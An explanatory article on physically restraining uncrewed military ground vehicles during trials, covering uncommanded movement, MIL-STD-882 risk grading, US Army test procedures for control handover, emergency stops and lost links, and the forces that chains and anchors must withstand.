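# Physical restraint of autonomous military vehicles during trials: reasons, methods and limits

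## Why a vehicle under trial is held back

An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) has no driver aboard and is steered by a remote operator or by its own software. Armies use UGVs to clear mines, carry supplies and scout, and some UGVs carry weapons. While a UGV is still a prototype, the people testing or demonstrating it often physically restrain it. They chain it to an anchor, raise it on stands so that its wheels turn in the air, pen it in, or put a wall between it and everybody else.

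At a demonstration, a two-tonne prototype with its engine running might be chained by its towing eye to a concrete block, with the crowd behind a rope. The chain limits how far the vehicle can go if it moves without an order, and hangs slack while the vehicle obeys its operator. Engineers use the term "uncommanded movement" for any motion of the vehicle or its weapon that no authorised person or program ordered. If the chain and block hold, no part of the vehicle can get farther from the block than the length of the chain plus the distance from the towing eye to the vehicle's farthest corner. The organisers can work out that circle with a tape measure and keep the crowd outside it. Much of the appeal is that they can do this without knowing what might go wrong inside the machine.

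*Artist chains up thrashing robot dog to expose AI fears* (Forster, 2026) describes a robot dog at a Tokyo exhibition in January 2026 that charged at the crowd until a metal chain held it back. The lunge was a planned part of the artwork, whereas military testers worry that a vehicle will lunge unexpectedly.

### Movement without an order

*Testing of Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2008), a US Army Aberdeen Test Center procedure also known as TOP 2-2-540, states that UGVs have historically had a "high incidence of uncontrolled movement". It attributes this to radio interference, mechanical failures and software design, among other causes, and therefore calls for precautions that a test of a crewed vehicle would not normally need. The procedure gives no count, so the claim reflects testers' experience rather than a measured rate. That experience was extensive, since the Army's test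 command had run more than 100 robotic tests over 15 years by 2012, according to Swinson's *Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Ground Robots* (2012). The 2008 procedure covers machines weighing from a quarter of a pound to 70 tons, and its safety rules apply to demonstrations as well as formal tests.

A remotely driven vehicle acts on a stream of short radio messages, each with a value for throttle and steering. Interference can corrupt a message so that the receiver reads a value nobody sent, though good error-checking makes this rare. Interference can also block the messages altogether. If the receiver then holds the last value it got, a vehicle travelling at 10 km/h when the signal failed continues at that speed, and the operator's order to stop cannot reach it.

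A mechanical failure can make a vehicle move even when no message has been sent. A throttle linkage may stick open, the contacts of a motor relay may weld together, or a brake may slip on a slope. In an ordinary car, the driver feels the surge and presses the brake pedal. A UGV has nobody aboard to do that, and an order to stop will not work if it has to pass through the part that has failed.

Faults in software design are harder to foresee, since every component may be working as its makers built it. A controller that sends a value to the motors before it has read the joystick's position can make the vehicle lurch at power-up. One that stores commands when the radio signal drops can carry them out several seconds late, when the signal returns. The US Army Aberdeen Test Center warned that software-controlled systems may respond unpredictably to computer failures, power failures, power-up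 tests and maintenance interlocks (safety switches used during servicing). People tend to be standing next to the vehicle at these times, which makes unexpected movement more dangerous.

Robots can still move out of control. At a robot conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid robot fell on its back and thrashed its limbs after its remote-control connection reportedly failed, and engineers struggled to switch it off, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026). That was a civilian machine, but SWORDS, an armed Army robot, also reportedly moved by itself at a demonstration for officers shortly before it went to Iraq. A lost link does not always lead to uncontrolled movement. Russia's Shturm robot tank repeatedly lost contact with its command vehicle at its debut in autumn 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Russia's uncrewed robot tank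 fails during debut military display* (2026). The organisers put a driver aboard and the tank got stuck in a muddy ditch, but nobody reported a runaway.

### Who gives the orders

Whether movement is a sign of trouble depends on the mode of control. The table follows the Army's 2008 definitions but calls the "tethered" mode "control cable". The last column adds what each mode implies for a stationary vehicle.

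| Mode | How control works | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Control cable | Orders travel down a wire, for example an optical fibre | The vehicle stays put unless a fault moves it |
| Remote control | The operator watches the vehicle directly and gets no sensor signals back from it | The vehicle stays put unless a fault moves it |
| Teleoperation | The operator drives over a radio link, using video, sound and data from the vehicle | The vehicle stays put unless a fault moves it |
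| Semi-autonomy | Software runs at least one function and the operator runs others | The vehicle may move, if driving is one of the software's functions |
| Autonomy | The operator sets a mission and software carries it out | The vehicle moves, as its designers intended |

Any of these vehicles can move when the operator is not touching the controls. If the vehicle is operated by cable, remote control or teleoperation, this means that there is a fault or that an earlier command is still in effect. If the vehicle is autonomous, the movement may be normal, and a bystander cannot tell by looking whether it is.

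Autonomy also makes it harder to define an "uncommanded" movement. If the software mistakes a crouching spectator for tall grass and drives on, an authorised program has commanded that movement, and every part may be working. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recognises that the "control entity" directing an uncrewed system may be a human or software. The challenges it lists as peculiar to autonomy include unpredictable behaviour in tightly coupled systems and the possibility that a system will cause unintended harm in order to complete its mission. A chain limits how far the vehicle can travel, whether it moves without a command or on a bad one.

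Many current vehicles mix the modes. In October 2026 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA sent four UGVs across a range at Fort Knox. Software handled all the driving and detection, but a human had to approve any shot, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. This counts as semi-autonomous under the Army's definition. The MAUL, a Ford pickup that Forterra has converted for mine clearing, can drive itself or take orders from an operator, as Military Times reported in *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (2026). People standing near such a vehicle need to know which mode it is in. The 2008 procedure therefore calls for a strobe light on medium and large UGVs, which comes on whenever an operator logs in or the vehicle is working robotically.

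A tether usually limits how far something can go, but a "tethered" robot in Army papers may only be connected to a control cable, which carries commands, and could still run over its operator. An optical fibre, for example, would be too weak to hold back even a small vehicle. The US Army Aberdeen Test Center clearly did not rely on the cable for restraint, since it told testers to put a physical barrier, such as concrete highway dividers, between the operator and a cable-controlled vehicle until they had enough confidence in the controller.

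### How much risk, and which remedy first

American military engineers use MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, to decide how much protection a trial needs. The current edition is version E with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The definitions below come from the 2012 text of version E.

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, meaning unintended death, injury, illness or damage. Here, the hazard is a powered vehicle that can move without an order, and the mishap is the vehicle hitting someone. The standard grades severity, the size of the possible consequences, in four categories from Negligible (no lost working day and under $100,000 of damage) to Catastrophic (a death, permanent total disability, or a loss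 of $10 million or more). It grades probability, the likelihood of the mishap, from A (Frequent) to E (Improbable, generally less than one in a million), with level F for hazards that designers have eliminated. A matrix combines severity and probability into a risk grade of High, Serious, Medium or Low.

Suppose our two-tonne prototype could kill someone, and the testers think that, with the crowd close by, such an accident is likely at some time in the vehicle's life. The severity is then Catastrophic and the probability Occasional, which gives a grade of High on the matrix. A sound chain could lower the grade to Serious by making the accident Remote, or to Medium by making it Improbable. Medium is the lowest grade on this matrix for a hazard that can kill, unless somebody eliminates the hazard itself. The chain doesn't reduce the severity, because the vehicle could still kill anyone who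 wanders inside the circle.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. Engineers use the term constantly, though the 2012 text does not define it. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test centre that still works from version E, does define it in its rules, *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026). Initial risk is the level before mitigation, and residual risk is the level after it. The rules add that a probability means nothing without a stated period of exposure. The same vehicle on the same chain poses a different risk during ten minutes in front of a crowd than over a year of daily testing.

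The Department of Defense acknowledges that the probability of failure of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data, as it often can for hardware. Its standard therefore requires more analysis and testing the more severe the consequences could be and the more control the software has over the machine. This is a good argument for restraint early in a trial, because if nobody can estimate the chance that the vehicle will lurch, it makes sense to limit the damage a lurch can do.

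Restraint is nevertheless not the first remedy to reach for. The standard ranks remedies in decreasing order of effectiveness:

1. Choose a design that eliminates the hazard.
2. Alter the design to make the mishap less severe or less likely.
3. Add engineered features or devices.
4. Add warning devices.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

The Air Force centre's rules explicitly place physical guards and barriers after design measures and before warnings and procedures. If a vehicle only has to be displayed, the organisers can remove its batteries, which protects people at least as well as a chain would. Gearing that limits the vehicle to walking pace is a design change. Chains, stands and barriers are engineered devices, as is an emergency stop that shares nothing with the vehicle's own computers. A strobe light is a warning, and having a steward tell people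 to keep back is a procedure.

Training comes last because people make mistakes, whereas a chain does not depend on the operator's attention. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex cites human error rates between 0.001 and 0.1 for safety-critical work. It does not let its analysts claim a probability below level C for a serious hazard if they rely on a human action to control it. Under the Pentagon's matrix, a lethal hazard at level C is still rated High. The Army's testers took a similar view of UGVs in 2008, concluding that even highly trained operators are, in most cases, not enough to resolve a safety problem.

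But the chain normally stays behind at the test site. The standard uses the term "event risk" for the risk of a particular hardware and software configuration during a particular event, such as a test or a demonstration. Restraint can greatly lower the event risk without changing the risk of the vehicle that soldiers will eventually drive.

### Three things people want from a trial

The people in charge of a trial have three aims, and much of the confusion about restraint comes from treating them as one. They want to keep anyone from being hurt during the trial, to find out what is wrong with the vehicle, and to have grounds for believing that it will be safe later without restraints.

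Restraint directly protects people during a trial, provided that it holds and that they stay out of the vehicle's reach. The second condition is easy to neglect once the vehicle has stopped. The US Army Aberdeen Test Center keeps spectators outside the hazardous zone until testers have made the system safe and verified that it is safe to approach.

Restraint helps testers find faults by letting them create conditions that might make the vehicle malfunction. With the wheels off the ground, they can weaken the radio signal until the receiver barely detects it and watch for sudden wheel movements that would be alarming on an open course. To learn why the wheels turned, the Center wants recordings of the sensor data, the picture of its surroundings that the vehicle built from that data, and the vehicle's decisions. Some faults will not appear on a stand because they occur only when the vehicle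 travels, such as when it drives behind a hill that cuts off its signal.

If a prototype stays still while chained, that is only weak evidence that it will be safe later. Suppose testers switch it on a hundred times and it never moves. A vehicle that lurched on three per cent of its switch-ons would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing that test (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Three per cent is far above one in a million, and the result holds only for the software and conditions of those hundred trials. According to the Army's procedure, critical hazards may also stay hidden until testers have operated a system near its maximum safe limit, and a chained vehicle gets nowhere near that limit. Swinson told an industry conference in 2012 that autonomous ground vehicles "inherently present catastrophic risks", which testers can control only as far as they have understood and proven them. Most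 of that proof has to come from driving, at first within the limits of a Safety Release, the Army document that lists a test item's hazards and the conditions under which soldiers may use it.

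## The restrained tests that come before free driving

Two US Army documents describe how testers get from a newly delivered prototype to a vehicle that drives freely. One is the general procedure of 2008, TOP 2-2-540. The other is the U.S. Army Aberdeen Test Center's *Safe Operation of Mobile Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2010), numbered TOP 02-2-541, which deals with the mobility of vehicles that a person drives from a distance. Neither sets out the whole path as a single list, but together they give this order:

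1. Review the documents and analyse how the vehicle could fail.
2. Unload the vehicle at a site where uncommanded movement can do no harm.
3. Run it with its wheels or tracks raised on stands.
4. Run it in a restrained or confined space.
5. Drive it on an open course.

### From the paperwork to the stands

The first step is a review of documents, without the vehicle. Under the 2008 procedure, the developer hands over a safety assessment report, a preliminary hazard assessment and a specification of what the software is supposed to do, among other papers. Testers also study the results of the developer's own software tests and any reports of software problems. The Army believes a thorough review can reduce physical testing and even lower the risk grade in the Safety Release. That seems optimistic for a prototype, whose documents may describe an earlier version of the software. The review is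 more useful for helping testers decide where to look for faults.

The main tool for this is a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part could fail and trace what would happen next. For a two-tonne prototype, one entry might cover the sensor that measures how far the throttle is open. If the sensor's wire breaks, the controller may read the throttle as closed and keep opening it to compensate. The engineers would grade that failure as Catastrophic and would know to test it by disconnecting the wire once the vehicle was on stands.

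Unloading comes next, and it is awkward because the vehicle has just spent hours shaking on a trailer, someone may have reconnected its batteries, and people are standing around the ramp undoing straps. The Army asks for a site with "positive controls" against injury or damage but does not list them. A fenced yard with the ramp facing an earth bank would be one way to comply. Because the Army keeps UGVs off the test centre's roads, the crew may have to load and unload the vehicle again whenever they change sites. They often drive it on and off the trailer with a wired controller, but for the first unloading a winch avoids relying on a controller that nobody at the site has tested.

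Next, testers raise the vehicle on stands. The 2010 procedure calls for running it this way "wherever possible" before taking it onto a course. It also requires testers to set minimum distances for people in front of, behind and beside the vehicle, allowing for uncommanded movement at full throttle. These distances make sense even around a raised vehicle, because if it slips off its stands with the wheels spinning, it will shoot forward as soon as the tyres grip.

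While the vehicle is raised, testers can compare what the operator's screen shows with what the vehicle is actually doing. They check the gear, the brakes, the engine power and the position of any moving parts by eye and with instruments separate from the vehicle's own. If the screen shows the brake on when it is off, someone will eventually walk up to a vehicle that is free to move and could be killed.

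The documents are not fully consistent about the order of the tests. For any UGV that could injure or kill, testers must verify an independent emergency stop before any other testing or training, but the 2010 text puts the control-handover test before the shutdown test. To follow both instructions, a team has to do at least a basic check of the stop first and test it in detail after the handover test.

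### The control-handover test

Many UGVs have two controllers. One is a hand-held unit that plugs into the vehicle and is used to move it around a workshop. The other is the operator control unit, a remote workstation from which a soldier normally drives the vehicle by radio. The handover test shows which one controls the vehicle when both are switched on.

Testers start with the vehicle on stands and the workstation off. One of them uses the wired controller to make small changes to speed, braking and steering. A colleague switches on the workstation, and both look for a sign that the wired controller is still in control. The colleague then tries to take over from the workstation. Next they unplug the wired controller and let the workstation take control. Finally they plug the wired controller back in and see whether it can regain control. For each attempted takeover, they record whether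 the second controller could take and keep control.

The most dangerous result is that the workstation takes over while the cable is still plugged in. The person holding the wired controller is within a cable's length of the vehicle, but the person at the workstation may be in another building and not know anyone is there. Unplugging the cable can reveal a second fault, because a badly designed vehicle will set off immediately if somebody has left the workstation's throttle at 30 per cent.

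Under the 2010 procedure, testers check for a lockout that stops the workstation from interrupting the wired controller. For the reverse case, where the wired controller interrupts the workstation, they only have to describe which controller has precedence. There is a good argument for giving the wired controller precedence, since its operator is beside the vehicle and can see who is in the way.

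In this test, the testers deliberately create a conflict over who is driving while someone stands close to the vehicle. If the vehicle were on the ground, it could run that person over if something failed. With the vehicle on stands, a failure only spins the wheels, and the testers record the result.

Testers cannot do the full check of fine control while the vehicle is on stands, because it includes two slow laps of a figure-of-eight course no more than one and a half times as wide as the vehicle. They therefore try the controllers on the raised vehicle first, then lower it, remove the restraint and do the full checks. They also recommend how many safety observers a workshop will need whenever somebody moves the vehicle by cable.

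### The emergency shutdown test

Testers begin by listing every means of stopping the vehicle in an emergency. The list may include a radio-operated stop that the test centre has installed, another from the developer, and a panic button on the hull. The U.S. Army Aberdeen Test Center is particularly interested in stops that are independent of the vehicle's own data link. (How engineers build such a device is the subject of a later section.)

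The team restrains or confines the vehicle, powers it up and commands a slow, wide turn, so that the wheels or tracks are running while the steering holds a curve. They then trigger the stops one at a time, setting the vehicle turning again before the next. For each stop, they record its effect on the vehicle and how quickly it followed. They also judge whether the remote operator and the person holding the independent stop could both tell that the vehicle was safe to approach.

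The Center does not explain the choice of a curve, but the drive and the steering are both active in one, so testers can see whether a stop acts on both. If a stop cuts the engine but leaves the steering motor live, a turning wheel could still crush the hand of a mechanic reaching into the wheel arch. The test would also expose a stop that works only after a long delay. At 10 km/h, every half-second of delay adds 1.4 metres to the distance a free vehicle covers before it begins to slow down.

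Testers restrain the vehicle first because they have to set it moving before they know whether they can stop it. If a stop failed on an open field, the vehicle would keep moving and they would have one fewer way to halt it. If it was the first stop they tried, they would not yet have reason to trust any of the others. The panic button is even harder to test on a free vehicle, because somebody has to reach the hull to press it.

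Passing the shutdown test on stands, however, shows little about how well the brakes work. If the two-tonne prototype has four wheels of 30 kg each, the wheels spinning in the air hold at most 6 per cent of the energy the whole vehicle would have at the same speed. A worn brake that stops the wheels quickly on a stand may therefore take far too long to stop the vehicle on a road. The test shows that the order to stop gets through and has an effect. Testers measure the stopping distance later, on a course.

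### The lost-link test

With the vehicle indoors, testers gradually take away the operator's radio link. They connect the workstation to the vehicle by cable and put variable attenuators in the line, which absorb a chosen share of the signal. Each 6 decibels of loss cuts the signal's power to about a quarter, as doubling the distance between transmitter and receiver would in open space. Ten such steps are equivalent to moving about a thousand times farther away.

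Under the 2010 procedure, the test runs as follows:

1. Tell the vehicle how long to wait after losing the link before it begins its lost-link behaviour. If there is a choice of behaviours, pick one that is easy to see, such as a hard turn or backing up.
2. In a restrained or confined area, run through a fixed set of manoeuvres with the attenuators set low.
3. Weaken the signal by one step and run the same manoeuvres again, noting any change in the vehicle's responses or the operator's picture.
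4. Repeat until the link fails, and record what the vehicle and the workstation do.
5. Leave the link down for three minutes, or for 20 per cent longer than the programmed wait, whichever is longer.
6. Strengthen the signal in steps half as large as before, waiting 30 seconds after each, until the link returns. Record what the vehicle does then.

The long wait in step 5 gives undocumented behaviour time to appear. If the programmed wait is 30 seconds, the team watches for the full three minutes, and if it is ten minutes, they watch for twelve. The rule is weakest for programmed waits between these two. If the wait is two and a half minutes, for example, the watch ends only 30 seconds after the lost-link behaviour is due to begin, so a cautious team would watch for longer.

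Damaged messages can make the vehicle jerk as the signal weakens, the throttle can stay at its last value when the link fails, and the vehicle can carry out stored commands when the link returns. Raising the signal strength in small steps also shows whether the link returns at about the level where it failed. If it does, a vehicle at the edge of its range may repeatedly lose and regain contact with its operator.

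Without restraint, the testers would have to let go of the controls of a moving vehicle and wait to see what it did. Some civilian testers do work in the open, using the *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Radio Communications Line-of-Sight Range* to find the greatest distance at which an operator can still steer a robot and see well enough through its cameras to do the job. This measures range more realistically than the Army's bench test, which uses a cable that bypasses the antennas. The bench test would therefore miss a damaged antenna or one that the hull hides from the operator.

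Lag is also hard to predict from bench tests. The U.S. Army Aberdeen Test Center's *Teleoperated Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Latency Measurements* (2017) gives example results for the delay between an event in front of a robot's camera and its appearance on the operator's screen. The delay averaged 309 milliseconds in the laboratory and 312 outdoors with the robot next to the operator. But it rose to 410 milliseconds at 400 metres and fell to 300 at 600 metres, a pattern that could not have been predicted from the laboratory result. At 10 km/h, a vehicle travels more than a metre in 410 milliseconds.

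### Stands, chain, pen or cage

The Army tells testers to restrain or confine the vehicle for the shutdown and lost-link tests but lets them choose the method. The table compares the usual options, assuming each is strong enough to hold the vehicle.

| Restraint | What the vehicle can do | What the restraint hides | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands | Turn its wheels or tracks without travelling | Faults that appear under load; steering response; stopping distance | First power-up, control handover, first shutdown tests |
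| Chain | Move a few metres with its weight on the ground | Anything that happens at speed, or that needs more room than the chain allows | Demonstrations, first movement outdoors |
| Pen | Drive, steer and stop at low speed | Handling at speed; loss of radio at long range | Lost-link tests with real manoeuvres, slow driving on a new controller |
| Cage or net | Fly, climb or jump within a closed space | Behaviour at height or over a distance | Small aircraft, and machines that could get over a wall |

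Stands give the most protection but the least realistic driving. Wheels in the air need very little power, so a computer that restarts whenever the motors drag down the battery voltage may work perfectly until the vehicle has to climb a kerb. Defense Daily's *BAE Systems Rolls Out New Autonomous AMPV* (2026) reports an early lesson from the company's work on a self-driving version of the AMPV, a tracked armoured carrier. According to BAE vice president Bill Sheehy, a car slows down for a bend, but a heavy tracked vehicle needs extra power to turn, and the driving software had not allowed for this. A test on stands would probably have missed the mistake, because the raised tracks would have had no ground resistance to overcome.

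A chain puts the weight back on the wheels, so the vehicle can lurch and testers can see which way and how hard. Once the chain is tight, the results are hard to interpret because the wheels slip or the motor stalls, and the controller may react to the stall in a way it never would on a road. A chain is therefore a good safeguard for demonstrations, where operators mean to keep the vehicle still, but a poor choice for tests that need it to keep moving.

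A pen lets the vehicle actually drive, but the space needed grows quickly with speed. Suppose the prototype accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the operator takes a second to react, and the vehicle brakes at 3 metres per second squared. Reaching 10 km/h and stopping again takes 6 metres, while doing the same at 40 km/h takes about 63 metres, before any margin for a failed stop, so in practice pens are used for slow tests. They are still better than stands for the lost-link test, because the Army wants the operator to get past obstacles using a degraded picture, and the view hardly changes when the vehicle is raised on a stand.

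Testers can also combine methods. A vehicle on stands inside a walled bay has somewhere harmless to go if it falls off.

Flying vehicles need an enclosure with a roof. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Testing Overview* (2008) covers them separately. If testers bolt a small drone to a bench, they can run its motors but learn little about how it flies, and a tether that pulls tight in mid-air can bring the drone down. Inside a net, the drone can fly freely until it reaches the edge. The University of Michigan opened a large outdoor netted enclosure, M-Air, in 2018. Wind and satellite navigation signals pass through the netting, so the drone flies in some real conditions, though it cannot go far enough to lose its operator's signal.

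A legged robot that loses its balance can injure a bystander or wreck itself without going anywhere. Testers often attach such a robot to an overhead line that stays slack unless the robot falls. Teams used these lines at the 2013 trials of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots. DARPA removed them for the 2015 finals, and several robots fell over. A line that carries even a little of the robot's weight can make poor balance look adequate. Because the line protects mainly the robot, the area still needs a fence or cage if the robot can walk off or throw out a limb.

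### Onto the open course

The US Army Aberdeen Test Center says testers should not take a vehicle onto a course until they have "a reasonable level of confidence" that it will not move without an order. It does not specify a number of trouble-free runs, so the decision rests on judgement. On the course, the vehicle should still not share the facility with other experimental systems, and cameras should cover the whole area so that people can watch from a safe distance. Testers may also use software to predict where radio signals to the vehicle and its emergency stop will be weak, so that they can keep the vehicle away from places where the stop would not work.

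Driving on an open course quickly exposes problems that tests on a stand cannot. The Army's 2010 procedure includes results from a Humvee that operators drove both from the driver's seat and remotely. The remote operators could not feel the road through the steering wheel, so they corrected the vehicle only after they saw it drifting, and their corrections were generally ten times as large as those of a driver aboard. They kept to the requested speed up to 25 mph (40 km/h), but above that they drove 7 to 23 mph too slowly on straight roads. On dirt, the vehicle briefly went out of control several times as it came out of tightening bends. The testers recommended a limit of 20 mph off road. Every electronic part may have been working correctly throughout, so even lengthy restrained tests could have found no fault.

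A British test for farm robots, ARRNet's *UGV* (2025), skips the restrained stage and starts on a flat, marked field. The robot must drive forward 5 metres at half a metre per second and then stop within half a metre, three times in a row. The first version, from August 2025, had no emergency-stop check, and a revision a month later added one as "Step 0". Skipping restraint is defensible for a small machine at this speed, because people can usually step out of the way. However, the criteria leave little margin for error. The robot is allowed a full second to respond to a command, and if it takes that long to respond to "stop", it travels the full half-metre before it begins to brake. Skipping restraint would also be a bad approach for a two-tonne vehicle, or for any robot whose faults could make it go faster than its operator asked.

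### Vehicles that drive themselves

The 2010 procedure explicitly excludes autonomously controlled vehicles. Its handover, shutdown and lost-link tests are meant for vehicles that a person drives over a cable or radio link. The 2008 procedure does cover autonomous vehicles, so its rules on unloading and stands apply to them, but it lists its specific methods for testing autonomous navigation, obstacle avoidance and target acquisition as not yet developed.

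The shutdown test carries over to an autonomous vehicle with little change, because it does not matter whether a person or software is driving when an observer presses the button. The lost-link test is harder to adapt because designers may intend an autonomous vehicle to continue its mission after losing its radio link. Testers therefore have to know the mission plan before they can call turning wheels a fault. The handover test must also cover the driving software, including whether it resumes driving when the operator lets go of the controls.

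Guidance on testing autonomous vehicles was slow to arrive. In a 2018 defence briefing on system safety, Demmick listed the verification of autonomous functions among critical gaps where no meaningful safety guidance or policy existed. The Army's 2017 procedure on lag did not cover autonomous systems. In 2020 the Army issued TOP 02-2-547, the U.S. Army Aberdeen Test Center's *Creation of Autonomous Vehicle Testing Scenarios*, which covers autonomous vehicles that might use public roads. Testers run the vehicles through traffic scenarios on a controlled course. Before the first scenario, they must know how well the basic vehicle accelerates, brakes and steers, so that they do not mistake a weak brake for a software fault. They must also check that the emergency stop works and that a driver can take over. The document contains no restrained stage of its own and refers testers to the 2009 edition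 of the general UGV procedure for more information.

A test procedure built around lanes and traffic signs is of limited help with a combat vehicle crossing a wood. C4ISRNET's *US Army eyes new ways to evaluate autonomous vehicles* reported that, ahead of a competition for light robotic combat vehicles due to start in 2023, Army staff were still working out how to certify the technology. The vehicles have since advanced. The four self-driving UGVs that DARPA tested at Fort Knox in October 2026 could cross rough country at least as fast as a human driver, according to Tom's Hardware, and DARPA scheduled further trials with serving soldiers for December.

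*ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* (Gaydon and Barrett, 2026) reports that the Army's test command is also moving away from a model in which contractor tests, government development tests and operational tests follow one another with little feedback in between. That change concerns whole programmes and does not require testers to take a vehicle off its stands early. It could, however, bring new software versions to the test site more often, and the team would have to decide how many restrained tests to repeat for each one.

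For ordinary cars and vans, the Army uses a safety driver instead of a chain. In November 2026 it began a trial at Fort Benning of self-driving vehicles for moving people and supplies around bases. El Cronista's *Robotaxis could be coming to US Army bases* reports that human drivers spend the first few weeks mapping approved routes, and a safety driver then rides in each vehicle before any switch to driverless operation. The safety driver can brake if the software makes a mistake, and the vehicle drives on real roads from the start. A UGV with no driver's seat cannot be tested this way.

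## Whether the chain, anchor or barrier will hold

Restraint protects people only while it holds, so somebody has to work out how hard the vehicle could pull on it. On level ground, friction limits the pull, because the tyres slip once the force exceeds their grip. The maximum friction is roughly the vehicle's weight multiplied by a coefficient, which is about 0.8 for rubber on dry tarmac. A 1,000 kg vehicle weighs 9.8 kilonewtons (kN), so its steady pull cannot exceed about 7.8 kN, however powerful its motor. The two-tonne prototype could pull twice as hard, at up to 15.7 kN.

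A slope, an angled chain or metal tracks can raise the limit. If the vehicle points down a 10-degree slope, part of its weight also pulls on the chain, and the 1,000 kg vehicle can reach 9.4 kN. A chain that runs down from the towing eye to a ring in the ground presses the tyres harder onto the road, increasing their grip. With the chain at 20 degrees, the maximum pull is about 11.8 kN, 50% more than on a level chain. Metal tracks that bite into soil may also grip better than the coefficient for tyres implies.

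### What slack does to the force

These figures assume that the chain is already tight when the vehicle starts to pull. If the chain is slack, the vehicle can build up speed before it tightens. Suppose the 1,000 kg vehicle accelerates at 3 metres per second squared over 1.5 metres of slack. Its speed when the chain tightens is √(2 × 3 × 1.5) = 3 metres per second, about jogging pace, and its kinetic energy is ½ × 1,000 × 3² = 4,500 joules.

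The chain and anchor must absorb that energy as they stretch. If they behave like a spring, the force rises evenly from zero to a peak F over a stretch x, so the average force is half the peak. The work done equals the vehicle's energy, so ½Fx = ½mv², which gives F = mv²/x. With a stretch of 5 cm, the peak is 1,000 × 9 ÷ 0.05 = 180,000 newtons (180 kN), about 23 times the steady pull.

The stretch is the least certain number here. A short steel chain hardly stretches within its rated load, so most of the 5 cm would have to come from a bending bracket or an anchor that gives a little. If everything is stiffer, the peak force is higher. The vehicle could also accelerate harder. Its wheels push with only 3 kN in the example, and if they pushed as hard as their grip allowed, the peak force on the same chain and anchor would be about 300 kN.

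Makers sell chain by its working load limit, the largest load they intend it to carry in normal use. The safety factor is the breaking load divided by the working load limit, so a chain that breaks at 120 kN and has a safety factor of four has a working load limit of 30 kN. This is well above the 7.8 kN that the vehicle can pull with. The safety factor is meant to cover wear, small defects and rough handling, but if the chain is slack, a single jerk can load it to its breaking point. The table shows what would happen to this chain in the example above. The figures include the wheels' push while the chain stretches, so the last one is slightly above 180 kN.

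| Loose chain | Speed when it tightens | Peak force | Effect on the 30 kN chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 kN | Within the working load limit |
| 10 cm | 0.8 m/s | 50 kN | Over the limit, but the chain should survive |
| 50 cm | 1.7 m/s | 107 kN | Close to breaking |
| 1.5 m | 3.0 m/s | 183 kN | The chain breaks |

Even with no slack, the peak force is twice the wheels' 3 kN push, because the vehicle gains a little speed as the chain stretches. Testers should therefore allow for at least twice the maximum steady pull, or about 16 kN for this vehicle. In the table, cutting the slack by 93 per cent, from 1.5 metres to 10 cm, still leaves more than a quarter of the peak force.

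The restraint should normally have no slack, but some demonstrations and tests need the vehicle to move a few metres. The restraint then needs an energy absorber, such as a folded strap whose stitching tears at a set force. An absorber set to 12 kN would stop the vehicle in the example over half a metre, with 3 kN resisting the pull of the wheels and the other 9 kN slowing the vehicle. The setting must be well below the rating of every other part but above the steady pull, or the vehicle can keep driving until the strap runs out. The testers must add the half-metre to the distance the vehicle can reach, and replace the strap after one use.

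### The weakest part

A restraint consists of a chain, an anchor, an attachment point on the vehicle and the shackles that join them, and it is only as strong as the weakest of these. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' construction safety manual, *EM 385-1-1* (2003), allows only alloy chain for rigging and requires an inspection before first use and every week afterwards. According to OSHAcademy's training summary of the manual, *511 EM 385-1-1 Chapters 9-15*, the attachments on a multi-leg chain sling must have a working load limit at least as high as the chain's, and shackles must be clearly marked with their maker, size and limit. The summary also warns against painting the hardware without the maker's approval, because paint can hide defects. These rules are for lifting loads, but they apply equally well to a restraint, which may sit unloaded for weeks and then take its full load in a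 tenth of a second.

A shackle is strongest when the pull runs straight through the middle of its bow. If the vehicle turns and drags the chain sideways, the shackle can open or its pin can bend, and repeated jerks can unscrew a pin not secured with wire. A cheap bolt used in place of a lost pin may look much the same but fail at a fraction of the load.

Testers have most reason to doubt the attachment point on the vehicle. On a prototype, an eye may be meant only for winching the vehicle slowly onto a trailer, and the plate behind it may be thin enough to tear. Lifting handles and bumper brackets are worse attachment points. The developer should be able to say what load the eye can take and in which directions. If not, testers can pass a rated sling around the chassis or an axle, as long as it doesn't touch a sharp edge or a moving part.

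### What the chain is fixed to

The concrete block in the opening example sits on the ground and resists by friction, which also limits how hard the vehicle can pull. If the coefficient of friction is 0.5 for concrete on tarmac and 0.8 for the tyres, the block must weigh at least 1.6 times as much as the vehicle, or the vehicle can tow it away. For the two-tonne prototype that means 3.2 tonnes, or about 1.3 cubic metres of concrete, before any allowance for a jerk. A block that slides a little softens the jerk, but the sliding also shifts the circle that the vehicle can reach.

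The strength of an anchor in soil depends partly on the soil, which has no factory rating. A stake usually fails by tilting, because the pull near its top levers it over and pushes the earth aside. Rain makes this easier. A rigging course from Integrated Publishing advises fixing lines close to the ground when the anchor is a tree or stump, and never using a dead tree or a rotten stump. Where no natural anchor is strong enough, the course suggests stakes, singly or in combination, or a "deadman", a log buried in a trench. Before relying on any of these, testers can pull on the anchor with a winch and a load gauge, ideally with more than the expected peak force, and watch for movement.

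A parked truck can fail as an anchor. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes a case at Lajas, Puerto Rico, in August 2011. A contractor's crew was trying to bring down a tethered radar balloon as a thunderstorm approached. They had just moved the winch truck that held the tether to line it up with the wind and had set the parking brake, but none of them could remember putting the wheel chocks back. When the storm arrived, the balloon dragged the truck off its pad and over two embankments before a third stopped it.

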